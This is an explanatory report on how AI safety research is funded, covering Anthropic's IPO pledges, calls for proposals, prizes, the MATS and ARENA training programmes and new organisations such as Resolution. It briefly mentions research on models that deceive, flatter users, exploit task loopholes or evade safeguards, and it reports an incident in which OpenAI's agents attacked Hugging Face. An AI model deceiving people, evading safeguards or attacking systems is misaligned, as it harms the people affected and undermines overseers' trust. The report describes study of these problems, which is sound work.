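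All of these pledges are in shares, so their value changes with the share price. Anthropic's share price ranged from $73.85 to $122.18 in its first two weeks of trading, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

| Pledge | At $73.85 (25 November) | At $83 (offering price) | At $122.18 (3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $100 billion | $112 billion | $165 billion |
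| Public Benefit Fund's first 5% | $63 billion | $71 billion | $104 billion |
| Shares reserved to match staff gifts | $41 billion | $46 billion | $67 billion |

The founders' pledge gained about $65 billion in eight days, roughly 65 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

### Where the $40 billion comes from

Berger explained his projection in a July debate, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?* He estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors together held perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy, and thought it reasonable that they might spend 10% of it a year. He was discussing an earlier estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI at about $220 billion, more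 than half of Berger's total. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so this value depends on what private investors would pay.

The $40 billion would cover every cause, from vaccines to animal welfare. Berger expects historically large increases for AI safety but did not say what share it would receive. He expects well under half of the new money to follow Coefficient Giving's advice and stressed that the range of possible totals is very wide. Ransohoff's own range is $37 billion to $100 billion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*.

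Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who debated Berger, thought the real figure could be much lower. He said wealthy people had tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year during earlier booms. At those rates, $400 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Private foundations must pay out 5%, which would be $20 billion on the same sum.

Reich was particularly worried about donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them decide later where the money should go, with no legal deadline for paying it out. Berger replied that these accounts pay out about 20% a year on average, far more than most foundations. Reich answered that some donors still leave their money untouched for decades, which the average doesn't show. They may both be right, and the average is a poor guide to how Anthropic's employees will give, since most of them have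 never had this much to give. Reich also thought these employees might give faster than earlier donors, because anyone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has little reason to save money for later.

### What a fall in valuations would do

A fall in AI share prices would have little effect on grants that funders have already paid. Unlike FTX, a donor whose shares lose half their value is usually still solvent, so a nonprofit would not normally have to return its grant to creditors.

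The value of pledges would shrink immediately. If Anthropic's shares fell to half the offering price, the founders' 80% would be worth $56 billion. That is still an enormous sum for AI safety, but donors who had planned to give to many causes might drop some of them. Projected giving could shrink further, because donors who feel poorer may also give more slowly. If the $400 billion halved and donors gave 5% of it a year instead of 10%, annual giving would fall from $40 billion to $10 billion.

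More funders would offer limited protection, because a fall in AI share prices could hit several of them at once. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's employees hold shares in rival companies, but investors often sell AI shares as a group. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reported that investors were selling technology shares more widely when Anthropic first closed below its offering price on 24 November. A slump could also delay OpenAI's own listing, which the company hopes will happen in 2027.

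Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how investors value those companies. This applies more to future funding than to current funding. Good Ventures was paying for most of Coefficient Giving's work well before Anthropic's listing, and Moskovitz first became rich through Facebook. But he was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, but did not identify the nonprofit. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the couple's future giving depends on Anthropic's share price.

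Research organisations could run short of money even if Good Ventures keeps giving at its present rate. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to expand now, partly so that they are ready to use new donors' money when it arrives. An organisation that doubles its staff on a three-year grant from 2026 will need more funding to pay them in 2029. If AI shares have fallen by then and few new donors have appeared, many such organisations will ask Coefficient Giving for larger renewals at the same time.

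## How do calls for proposals and prizes draw in new researchers?

A public call for proposals can reach researchers who don't already know the funder, whereas unsolicited applications come mostly from people who do. Open Philanthropy opened such a call in early 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million on it within five months. Its technical safety team had granted that much in all of 2024, according to *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy* (2025).

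### How the 2025 call worked

A researcher with ten years in another branch of machine learning may not know which safety problems are open or what a useful experiment would look like. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas in five groups. The groups roughly covered attacking and defending models in staged contests, studying deception and other sophisticated misbehaviour, looking inside models, finding principles that predict how models will behave, and a small set of alternative approaches. A separate guide described each area's technical problems, key papers and example projects, along with what a proposal had to include.

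The guide gave newcomers some of what they would otherwise need a mentor for, and they could use it without applying. One reader of a post by a member of Open Philanthropy's technical safety team (Mendel 2025, *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*) described using the call for proposals to get people thinking about which experiments they might want to run.

In its list of research areas, Open Philanthropy starred eight it was especially keen to fund and put a dagger beside three for which it would set a high bar. Insiders often learn a funder's preferences in conversation, but these marks let an outsider with two ideas see which one to submit. Open Philanthropy warned that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and did not rank areas by importance.

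Open Philanthropy gave daggers to new model designs that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to controlling AI far more capable than people. The last of these is a little surprising, because Open Philanthropy said it was far from confident that any existing technique would work on such systems. This may be because unconventional proposals are hard to judge. Mendel says that when the team neglects some kind of work, it is often because the team lacks the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad.

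Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. It told people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. An academic could therefore propose an idea in an afternoon, before giving up any other work for it. Those who passed this stage sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget. A short video call would usually be enough to decide on a small grant, while larger grants needed more discussion.

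The drawback is that evaluators can learn little about a stranger from 300 words, so newcomers without a reputation have to persuade them with the idea alone. Open Philanthropy reduced this problem by telling some applicants to revise and resubmit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* describes a similar two-stage process, in which applicants who pass the first stage get detailed feedback and can answer reviewers before the final decision. Those rejected at the first stage get none, although they may be the newcomers who need it most.

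Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and the different types suited people at different points in their careers:

| Type of grant | What it could do for a newcomer |
|---|---|
| Research expenses, such as computing power or access to commercial models | Lets someone with a salary try a safety experiment without changing jobs |
| A single project lasting six months to two years | Pays the salaries of the researcher and collaborators |
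| Start-up money for an academic laboratory | Reaches new professors, and people still applying for professorships, as they choose what their laboratory will study |
| General support for an existing research organisation | Helps indirectly, if the organisation hires newcomers |
| Seed money for a new organisation or team | Lets an experienced researcher build a group, after closer checks than for other grants |

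The smaller grants probably mattered most to outsiders. In its separate *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance, Coefficient Giving preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggested that smaller projects try other funders first. It also generally preferred applicants who worked with an established institution. Someone trying out a new field may not need that much money and may not have colleagues in the field yet.

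A call can also start a conversation that changes the project. Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, partly by writing calls and partly by steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. His main example, which seems to predate the 2025 call, began when Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing power for one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something larger, and they founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should. They say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. But Gross had already approached a funder, so the story is better evidence that a grantmaker can enlarge a project than that a call can attract people who would never have applied.

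### What the call produced

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how many applications it received through the call, how many grants it made, or how many recipients were new to safety research. Its public grant database can't supply these figures, because a grant listed there for 2025 could equally have come from a renewal or a private conversation. Without a list of the call's grants, outsiders also can't count the resulting papers.

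The team's overall giving rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in 2025. If Open Philanthropy spent the $40 million it had planned on the call, that would account for a little over a third of the increase. The rest would include larger grants to established groups such as Redwood Research. The team also tripled its staff over about the same period, which would have allowed it to make more grants even without the call.

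There is better evidence that many researchers wanted the money. Open Philanthropy had described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand. Late that year, its advertisement for more grantmakers, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), mentioned "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year. The team had only three grantmakers and was having to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, which suggests that the call attracted more of them than the team could investigate.

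Whether it attracted new people is less clear. One of Mendel's colleagues, replying to his post, wrote that Mendel had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. That would be an important result if true, but the colleague was helping to recruit grantmakers, gave no figures, and was describing Mendel's grants in general.

After the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy suspected that some applicants had merely relabelled their existing research as safety work. Its 2025 call made relabelling harder, since each area had its own eligibility criteria and applicants might have to connect their work to specific dangers. To find out whether this worked, Open Philanthropy could compare what recipients published before and after their grants, and check whether they were still working on safety after the money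 ran out. It could also follow the applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of them moved into safety research anyway, the grants made less difference than they seemed to.

### Why the call did not stay open

The technical call closed to new applicants on 15 April 2025, as planned. Open Philanthropy kept the form open until 15 July for people it had asked to resubmit, and would consider late applications only if they were unusually strong. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) warned that replies would be slower because most staff had moved on to later stages of the project. The team hoped to reopen the call with more grantmakers, possibly permanently.

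Coefficient Giving had a separate call for proposals on AI governance, which it meant to keep open indefinitely but closed on 25 January 2026. This was apparently the call it closed to free its staff for active grantmaking. Its recruiters later wrote that they would rather have had enough staff to keep the call open and do active grantmaking too.

Preparing a call is also slow. According to MATS, a single section of a technical call usually requires a long literature review and the opinions of many outside researchers, and the 2025 call had 21 sections. Evaluators then have to read every submission, including the many they will reject. Staff who look for a founder instead at least know they are spending their time on a project the funder wants.

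The shift is less helpful to an academic who wants to try safety research for a year. Coefficient Giving is now looking for founders through Project Tailwind, and a professor with one promising experiment usually doesn't want to start an organization.

### Schmidt Sciences and its academic programme

Schmidt Sciences offers professors a familiar kind of grant. Its AI safety programme awarded $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. A professor could use that to pay students and run experiments without leaving the university.

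Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares the development of advanced AI to alchemy. Developers add data and computing power and hope that good properties will emerge, but they cannot reliably predict how a model will behave in new conditions. The foundation has three aims for the research in 2026. The first is to explain and forecast cases where models pursue something other than what people intended. The second is to develop tests and remedies that still work outside the laboratory. The third is to find ways to supervise AI that outperforms its supervisors and to deal with the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

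Open Philanthropy's call had begun with the possibility of human-level AI within a decade and the danger that such systems might develop goals that conflict with their developers' goals. Schmidt Sciences instead starts from faults that researchers have already found in AI systems, such as flattering users, deceiving them and exploiting loopholes in a task. It relates these to problems in other disciplines. For example, economists study how employers can get employees to act in the employer's interest without observing everything they do. Legal scholars study contracts that cannot foresee every situation, and control engineers study how to keep a machine stable when its surroundings are uncertain.

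This framing gives economists and engineers an obvious way to contribute, and they can see why the questions matter without accepting a forecast about human-level AI. Still, the two funders want much of the same research. Both ask for ways to estimate the chance of rare failures, ways to tell whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, and tests of whether safeguards would hold against an AI trying to evade them. Schmidt Sciences gives much more space to groups of interacting AI systems, a subject that Delaney and colleagues found companies had neglected.

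A broad framing also makes it easier for researchers to relabel existing work. Machine learning researchers have long studied why models fail on unfamiliar data, and many could describe their current projects in Schmidt Sciences' terms without changing them. The foundation accepts proposals that match none of its listed questions as long as they clearly advance its aims. This lets in good ideas that nobody at the foundation had thought of, but also the relabelling that troubled Open Philanthropy in 2015. Schmidt Sciences' reviewers therefore have to work out what an applicant would do differently with the money.

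### Paying for results

With a grant, the funder bears most of the risk that a project will fail. A prize shifts that risk to the entrants.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for promising proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows even when a convincing falsehood would earn it a better score in training. The centre received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 entries $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, but the centre got many people to think hard about a question that few had worked on before.

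The Inverse Scaling Prize, also from 2022, rewarded people for finding tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Larger models usually do better, so an exception may be an early sign of a problem that will grow. The organisers had $250,000 to give away, including a grand prize of $100,000. They judged that no entry deserved the grand prize or a second prize, and awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each, for a total of $55,000, less than a quarter of the pool. A funder that had given out the full $250,000 in grants could not have recovered the difference when the results proved modest.

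The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran a third competition, SafeBench, for new tests of AI safety. Eight winners shared $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences. Open Philanthropy included SafeBench among the other funding sources it suggested to applicants in 2025.

The contests required very different amounts of work. Someone could enter the Alignment Research Center's contest with a few days of thought and no equipment. The Inverse Scaling Prize required a set of test questions, which the organisers then ran on large models. Building a good safety test for SafeBench could take a team months and require enough computing power to try it on several models. Few people can do that without other income, so such a contest is likely to favour students with stipends, professors and employees of well-funded groups. Someone who would have to leave a job to do the work needs a grant.

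Even a cheap contest uses a lot of unpaid time. About 70% of the 197 proposals submitted to the Alignment Research Center earned nothing. If each proposal took 40 hours, the center paid about $35 an hour for 7,880 hours of work. The same money would have supported fewer than three researchers for a year at $100,000 each. Three people could not have explored nearly as many ideas, but they would have had time to keep working on one after it first failed.

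A prize is a better choice than a call for proposals when a funder can recognise a good answer but doesn't know who will find it, and when a serious attempt requires few resources. Prizes are particularly useful for finding people without credentials, because judges can assess finished work instead of guessing what a stranger might do. They are a poor way to fund long experiments or research whose value may not be clear for years. They also save less staff time than one might expect, because someone qualified still has to read every entry.

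A $5,000 prize gives a newcomer a result to show, which can make their next 300-word application much more credible, though the prize will not keep anyone in the field for long.

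## How do funders train new researchers?

Calls for proposals and prizes suit people who can already do research, but donors also pay to train newcomers. The training ranges from short courses to fellowships with up to 15 months of mentored research.

### Introductory and engineering courses

Introductory courses explain the risks of advanced AI and the main lines of research on them. BlueDot Impact's courses have become an informal requirement for later stages of training. MATS (2026), for example, looks for applicants who know about as much as someone who has finished a BlueDot course. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that applications to BlueDot were growing by about 370% a year, compared with 40% to 70% at MATS.

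Many people get interested in less formal ways. In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, reports that a quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. Only 2% named MATS, but it was very new at the time.

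People who want to run experiments also need engineering skills. ARENA, a course in London, teaches the machine learning that safety research requires. Its round in May and June 2026 lasted five weeks, starting with an optional week on fundamentals. Participants then spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, mostly programming in pairs, and finished with a week on their own projects. ARENA accepted 35 of its 571 applicants (6%). Eight could not come and one left early, so 26 finished.

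These participants rated their own skill in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it, with slightly smaller gains in the other two subjects. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, which implies that the course saved them about a month. That may understate its value, because some people would never have finished alone. One participant told ARENA that the structure and motivation had mattered more than the speed. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* offers some support from TARA, a part-time course using ARENA's materials, whose participants put their average chance of completing the curriculum alone at 42%.

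The effect on careers is harder to see. Six of the 26 had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were applying for specific jobs, and two of those openings had come directly from being at ARENA.

### How MATS works

MATS began in late 2021 as a pilot with about five participants, whom the organisers of BlueDot's original course had nominated. Kidd, one of the participants, sent the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and they invited him to help run it. MATS now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and in 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three.

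The mentors work at AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits. Kidd said in January 2026 that MATS had just opened its first public application process for mentors. He compares MATS to an index fund because it supports many research approaches instead of betting on one forecast of how AI will develop. Mentors also have a say in selecting their fellows. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, has asked applicants to spend ten hours on a small interpretability project and present what they find.

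For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS replaced separate reviews by each mentor's group with a central process. About 2,200 people applied. Language models screened out those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against set criteria. On the main technical track, research skill counted for 50% of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. About 600 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors. Each mentor's group ranked its applicants, and MATS made offers to about 120 people, a little over 5% of the original applicants. For the autumn cohort, applicants also ranked the groups, and MATS used both sets of rankings to match them, according to Opportunities for Youth's *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026).

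One scoring rule at MATS works against experienced people from other fields. It multiplies an applicant's research score by 0.6 if their experience is distant from the work they want to do. A physicist who scores 8 out of 10 for research might get credit for only 4.8, which lowers the overall score by 1.6 points. This is reasonable if MATS wants people who can produce results in ten weeks, but less so if the aim is to bring in researchers who could lead a team after a year of adjustment.

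| Programme | Length | Support | Selection | What participants produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 5 weeks | Accommodation in London | 6% of applicants | Exercises and a short project |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget of $8,000 a month | About 5% of applicants (summer 2026) | A research plan and a poster |
| MATS extension | 6–12 months | Continued stipend, computing and mentoring | About 75% of fellows | Further research, often for publication |

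Most MATS fellows have their own project, which they define with their mentor in the first few weeks. An older MATS page, *Program Overview*, put mentors' time at one to two hours a week per fellow, or 10 to 20 hours over a ten-week programme. Research managers do much of the remaining supervision. They check on progress, help with stalled projects and advise on publication and job applications. This lets MATS train more people with the same number of mentors.

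MATS fellows who want to stay for the extension need their mentor's endorsement and must pass a double-blind review. In the winter of 2024–25, the extension lasted about four months, and fellows had to find outside funding for it. MATS now funds it, and fellows collectively spend more time in the extension than in the main programme.

### Doctorates and company fellowships

A doctorate gives a student much more time to learn research. Donors have funded some doctorates, as Open Philanthropy did at Berkeley in 2019. The university selects and supervises the student, who produces a thesis and usually several papers. Kidd recommends a doctorate to many people because fellows who arrive with research experience do much better at MATS.

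The drawbacks of funding doctorates are cost and time. Open Philanthropy expected a graduate student to cost $60,000 or more a year, which comes to at least $300,000 for a five-year doctorate. Kidd's central estimate for human-level AI is 2033, so a student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 would have only two years to use the training before then.

AI companies have begun to run fellowships. Kidd thought Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 2% of applicants, though he was recalling another organisation's figure. A company that runs a fellowship can observe potential employees for months before offering them a job. Many MATS fellows also have mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so these companies can get much the same benefit from a programme that donors pay for.

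### What a MATS fellow costs

MATS lists its donations by source. In 2025 it received $20.9 million in cash, 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures.

| Source of MATS's 2025 cash donations | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $15,453,260 | 74% |
| Good Ventures Foundation | $4,558,450 | 22% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $450,000 | 2% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $289,000 | 1% |
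| Four smaller donors | $140,694 | 1% |
| Total | $20,891,404 | |

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $6.2 million in donations for 2024, 65% of it from Coefficient Giving. Another $1.5 million came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had handled MATS's finances until that year. Some of that may have come from earlier Coefficient Giving grants, so MATS may have depended on Coefficient Giving in 2024 more than the 65% suggests.

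These donations are hard to match to particular fellows because more than half of the 2025 money arrived in a single payment in July, and some of it probably paid for 2026. If a year's donations cover everything a year's fellows receive, including the extension, the cost per fellow is roughly $87,000 with two cohorts of 120, as on the 2025 timetable, or $58,000 with three, as in 2026.

The higher estimate is more believable. Stipends alone average about $37,500 per fellow, assuming three-quarters of fellows stay for another six months at the same monthly rate. A total cost of $58,000 per fellow would leave about $20,000 for housing, meals, offices, computing and all of MATS's staff. If the 2025 cohorts had fewer than 120 fellows, the cost per fellow was above $87,000.

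ARENA is much cheaper because it is short. Open Philanthropy gave it £845,790 (about $1.04 million) for 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Each place cost about $12,000 if the grant paid for three rounds of 28 people, or about $19,000 if it paid for only two rounds.

### What former fellows do

About 80% of the people who finished MATS before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded an organisation in the field, according to MATS. Kidd adds that the 80% includes independent researchers who live on grants.

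Christopher Clay, an outsider, reached a similar figure for fellowships in general. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, a third of them from MATS. Clay estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety, but had no formal definition of such work and called the result directional. People who left the field may also be less likely to list a safety fellowship on their profile, which would make the true share lower.

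MATS surveyed its former fellows in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. Its report gives no response rate, but if MATS wrote to everyone it had trained, and that was close to the 446 people Kidd counted a few months later, about 28% replied. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to take part, so it treats the results as an upper bound on what the programme achieves.

The survey is more useful for what alumni thought they had gained. Greater skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. Some of MATS's value may therefore come from helping employers recognise people who were already good. This helps the field, because capable people whom nobody hires do no safety research, but it adds less than teaching the same number of people to do research they could not have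 done before.

None of these figures measures how many people work in AI safety because of a fellowship. MATS rejects about 95% of applicants and favours people with research experience and a strong wish to work on safety, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. If 60% of trainees would have done so, MATS added 20 people to the field for every 100 it trained, at a cost of about $435,000 per additional researcher. If only 30% would have, the cost falls to about $174,000.

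Finding the true number requires a comparison group. MATS now has one in its waiting list of people who narrowly missed an offer. It could compare those who never got a place with the lowest-ranked fellows in the same mentor's group, and see how many of each were doing safety research two years later. This would not measure any effect on the quality of their research.

### Do fellowships mainly serve AI companies?

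Some people in the field object that most fellowships work as internships for AI companies. They would rather see donors recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations.

Clay's figures suggest that the first complaint is exaggerated, at least for the nine fellowships combined. About 80% of all alumni were still working on safety, and most of those were at nonprofits, so fewer than 40% of all alumni can have been on companies' safety teams. The real share must be lower, because some work for governments or start-ups. Clay put another 4.5% in non-safety jobs at the leading AI companies.

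MATS may send a larger share of its alumni to companies than the nine fellowships do as a group, since several of the nine prepare people for policy work. MATS reports that more than 200 of its alumni work at places such as Anthropic, OpenAI, the British AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, but that total combines companies, governments and nonprofits, so it doesn't show what share work at companies.

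Fellows who join a company's safety team are arguably still doing what donors trained them for, and only a company's own staff can do some of that work, such as building a safety method into its products and checking that they still work well. However, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that companies usually fill those product jobs with engineers they already employ. Former fellows have a better chance of getting research posts, and nonprofits could also do some of that research.

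Even if the work is valuable, companies could pay for more of the training. In 2025 Google gave MATS computing credits worth about $100,000, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave in cash. Thinking Machines Lab also gave credits, of unstated value. Companies probably contribute more through the time their researchers spend mentoring, which also benefits the nonprofits that hire former fellows, but donors are still subsidising recruitment for some of the richest employers in the world.

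The complaint about experienced leaders has more support. The median MATS fellow is 27, a fifth of fellows have no bachelor's degree, and about 15% have a doctorate. The people MATS interviewed said employers lacked senior staff to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. Several interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

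Ten per cent of MATS alumni have co-founded organisations. Marius Hobbhahn paused a doctorate to join MATS in 2023 and then started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. But he was already doing safety research on a grant before MATS, and Kidd says the programme's main job with people of that calibre is to get out of their way.

MATS has begun to respond with a new track in its autumn 2026 cohort for people who want to found organisations or build the field. Kidd said in January that it was also considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. It would probably have to pay them far more than its current fellows, whose $5,000 monthly stipend is equivalent to $60,000 a year. Kidd estimates that even a junior engineer can earn about $350,000 at a leading AI company.

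## How do funders start and enlarge research organisations?

Many of the organisations that employ former fellows started with a small grant to a founder. In 2026, donors also began to fund organisations that planned to be large from the start. Resolution, a nonprofit that opened in June, had a $160 million commitment by July.

### From a founder to an organisation

Coefficient Giving seeks out founders for Project Tailwind, its call for new AI safety organisations. It uses talent scouts, offers a bounty for referring a successful founder and holds pitch days with other groups. It wants "philanthropic founders", people with an entrepreneur's drive who will provide something that markets won't. According to Coefficient Giving's *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, many of the most promising candidates will probably come from this outreach rather than the public form.

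People who do use the form start with an expression of interest. Staff invite the promising ones to send a proposal, hold a short pitch meeting with the best and aim to decide quickly afterwards. They warn that some applicants will get no reply. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Usual period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach |
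| Seed | $2–20 million | 18–36 months | Launch and expand the organisation |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not stated | Start a large organisation with an exceptional team, or expand a proven one |

A founder can receive a pre-seed grant as an individual. Part of the work at this stage is finding out whether the organisation should exist. Coefficient Giving tells founders to talk to people who already work on the problem. It will also consider funding a new team inside an existing organisation, which already has accountants and a reputation.

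A seed grant needs a legal recipient. Setting up an American charity can take months, so a new group may begin under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the grant and keeps the accounts, usually for a percentage of the money. MATS had a fiscal sponsor in its early years. Once the grant arrives, the founder can hire the first few researchers and someone to run operations. Without an operations hire, a founder who is good at research may spend most of the week on leases and visas.

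The former MATS fellow Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, which launched in May 2023 with eight people. Between August and December, three of Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000, according to *Regranting in 2026*. That would pay eight people $100,000 a year each for about five months. A grant of this size can keep a team together while it applies to a larger funder.

A Tailwind founder whose idea works could apply for seed money after three months, before the first grant runs out. Once an organisation has a track record, its donors can switch to general support, which lets its managers move money out of a failing project without asking permission.

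### Incubators, offices and shared computing

Some founders have an idea but no partner, or have never run an organisation. Incubators such as Catalyze Impact help them find a co-founder and prepare to launch. Halcyon Futures looks for experienced leaders and backs their new projects. Ryan Kidd of MATS advises both and co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office, according to MATS. These connections make it easy for a promising fellow to meet an incubator, but they probably help people outside this circle much less.

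A shared office lets a small team start work without signing a lease. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, runs hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer desks, computing power and grants, usually of $30,000 to $100,000. Applicants can ask for any combination, but the institute strongly prefers people who will work at a hub in person (*AI for Science & Safety Nodes*). In its 2026 call, it favoured projects that use AI to do most of the work, with funding for computing instead of a large team. Applicants could also let the institute pass their proposal to Lightcone Commons, so that another funder could consider it without a separate application.

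Critics consider Berkeley's AI safety community an echo chamber, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a New York Times report. They point out that its members live in the same shared houses, work in the same building and make the same grim predictions.

### Resolution

Resolution joins researchers from the British AI Security Institute's alignment team with Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how AI models learn. Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution, which plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By comparison, the Alignment Research Center, one of the best-known groups doing theoretical work, has eight.

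Its founders want sound reasons to expect, before anyone trains an AI far more capable than people, that it will behave as intended. They think this requires several kinds of theory in one organisation. In a method called debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Game theorists might prove that honesty is the winning strategy, but the proof would be of little use if training never led the systems to that strategy. Learning theorists would need to study whether it does. If the two groups worked in separate organisations and shared findings every six months, they would do so only six times in three years.

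Size also helps with security. AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with outsiders who cannot protect them, and a large organisation can spread the cost of protection over many projects.

Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after the first conversation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base alone is within the $100 million to $150 million the founders had hoped to raise at first. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called the grant the funder's biggest for technical safety so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

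A long commitment lets an organisation hire people and sign contracts that it otherwise couldn't. A group with one year's funding has to start raising the next year's after about six months, and it can't honestly promise a lasting job to a professor who would be giving up tenure. The conditional $52 million lets Resolution plan for the larger team without negotiating another grant, and Coefficient Giving can use the money elsewhere if hiring goes badly.

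Such a condition may tempt managers to hire people they would otherwise reject, so that the money is released. Resolution's announcement gives no hiring target, so outsiders can't tell how strong that temptation is. A condition based on the quality of the first hires would be safer than one based on headcount, though harder to judge.

### An institute for mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026. Twelve days after their first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him start the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He founded it with Andrew Critch, from the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to launch ten years earlier.

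The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the Bay Area for a semester, according to Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026). The first full semester begins in January 2027. Participants will attend seminars and join working groups, much as in a university department. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* adds that they will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would take too long.

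Professors can commit to a semester much more easily than to a new job, so the institute may reach people whom Resolution could not recruit. It will enlarge the field only if some of them keep working on safety after they go home. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview with Tsimerman, that the institute was still looking for donors to add to the initial $10 million. Jackson also says that Tsimerman had announced a job at OpenAI but founded the institute instead, whereas Hemmadi says he is taking leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI.

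### Redwood Research and Epoch AI

Redwood Research and Epoch AI already had track records when Coefficient Giving decided to enlarge them. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, while Stan reported that Redwood "runs on a $36m grant". The $36 million is most likely about one year's share, since two years at that rate would total $72 million. But Coefficient Giving has not broken its figure down by year, so the $36 million could also be a first instalment covering some other period. Either way, adding the two figures would probably count the same money twice.

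Redwood's work in the summer of 2026 is a good argument for supporting organisations and not just projects. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped work out what had happened. Redwood already employed people who could do this, whereas a group that first had to apply for a project grant could easily have missed the chance.

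Epoch AI mostly measures AI progress and does less research on how to make AI safe. Its grant is $68 million over three years, which will let it roughly triple its capacity, expand its data and testing work and study the economics of AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2022 and $8.5 million in April 2025. The funder's listed payments before October 2026 total about $25 million. The payment that month was $22.7 million, almost exactly a third of the new commitment, so it is probably the first year's share. If Redwood's grant works the same way, the $36 million is more likely to be a yearly amount.

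Epoch's donor could examine four years of the organisation's work before committing this much money. Resolution received more than twice as much in its second month, when its founders had individual records but nobody had yet seen them run Resolution.

### Why budgets now include automated research

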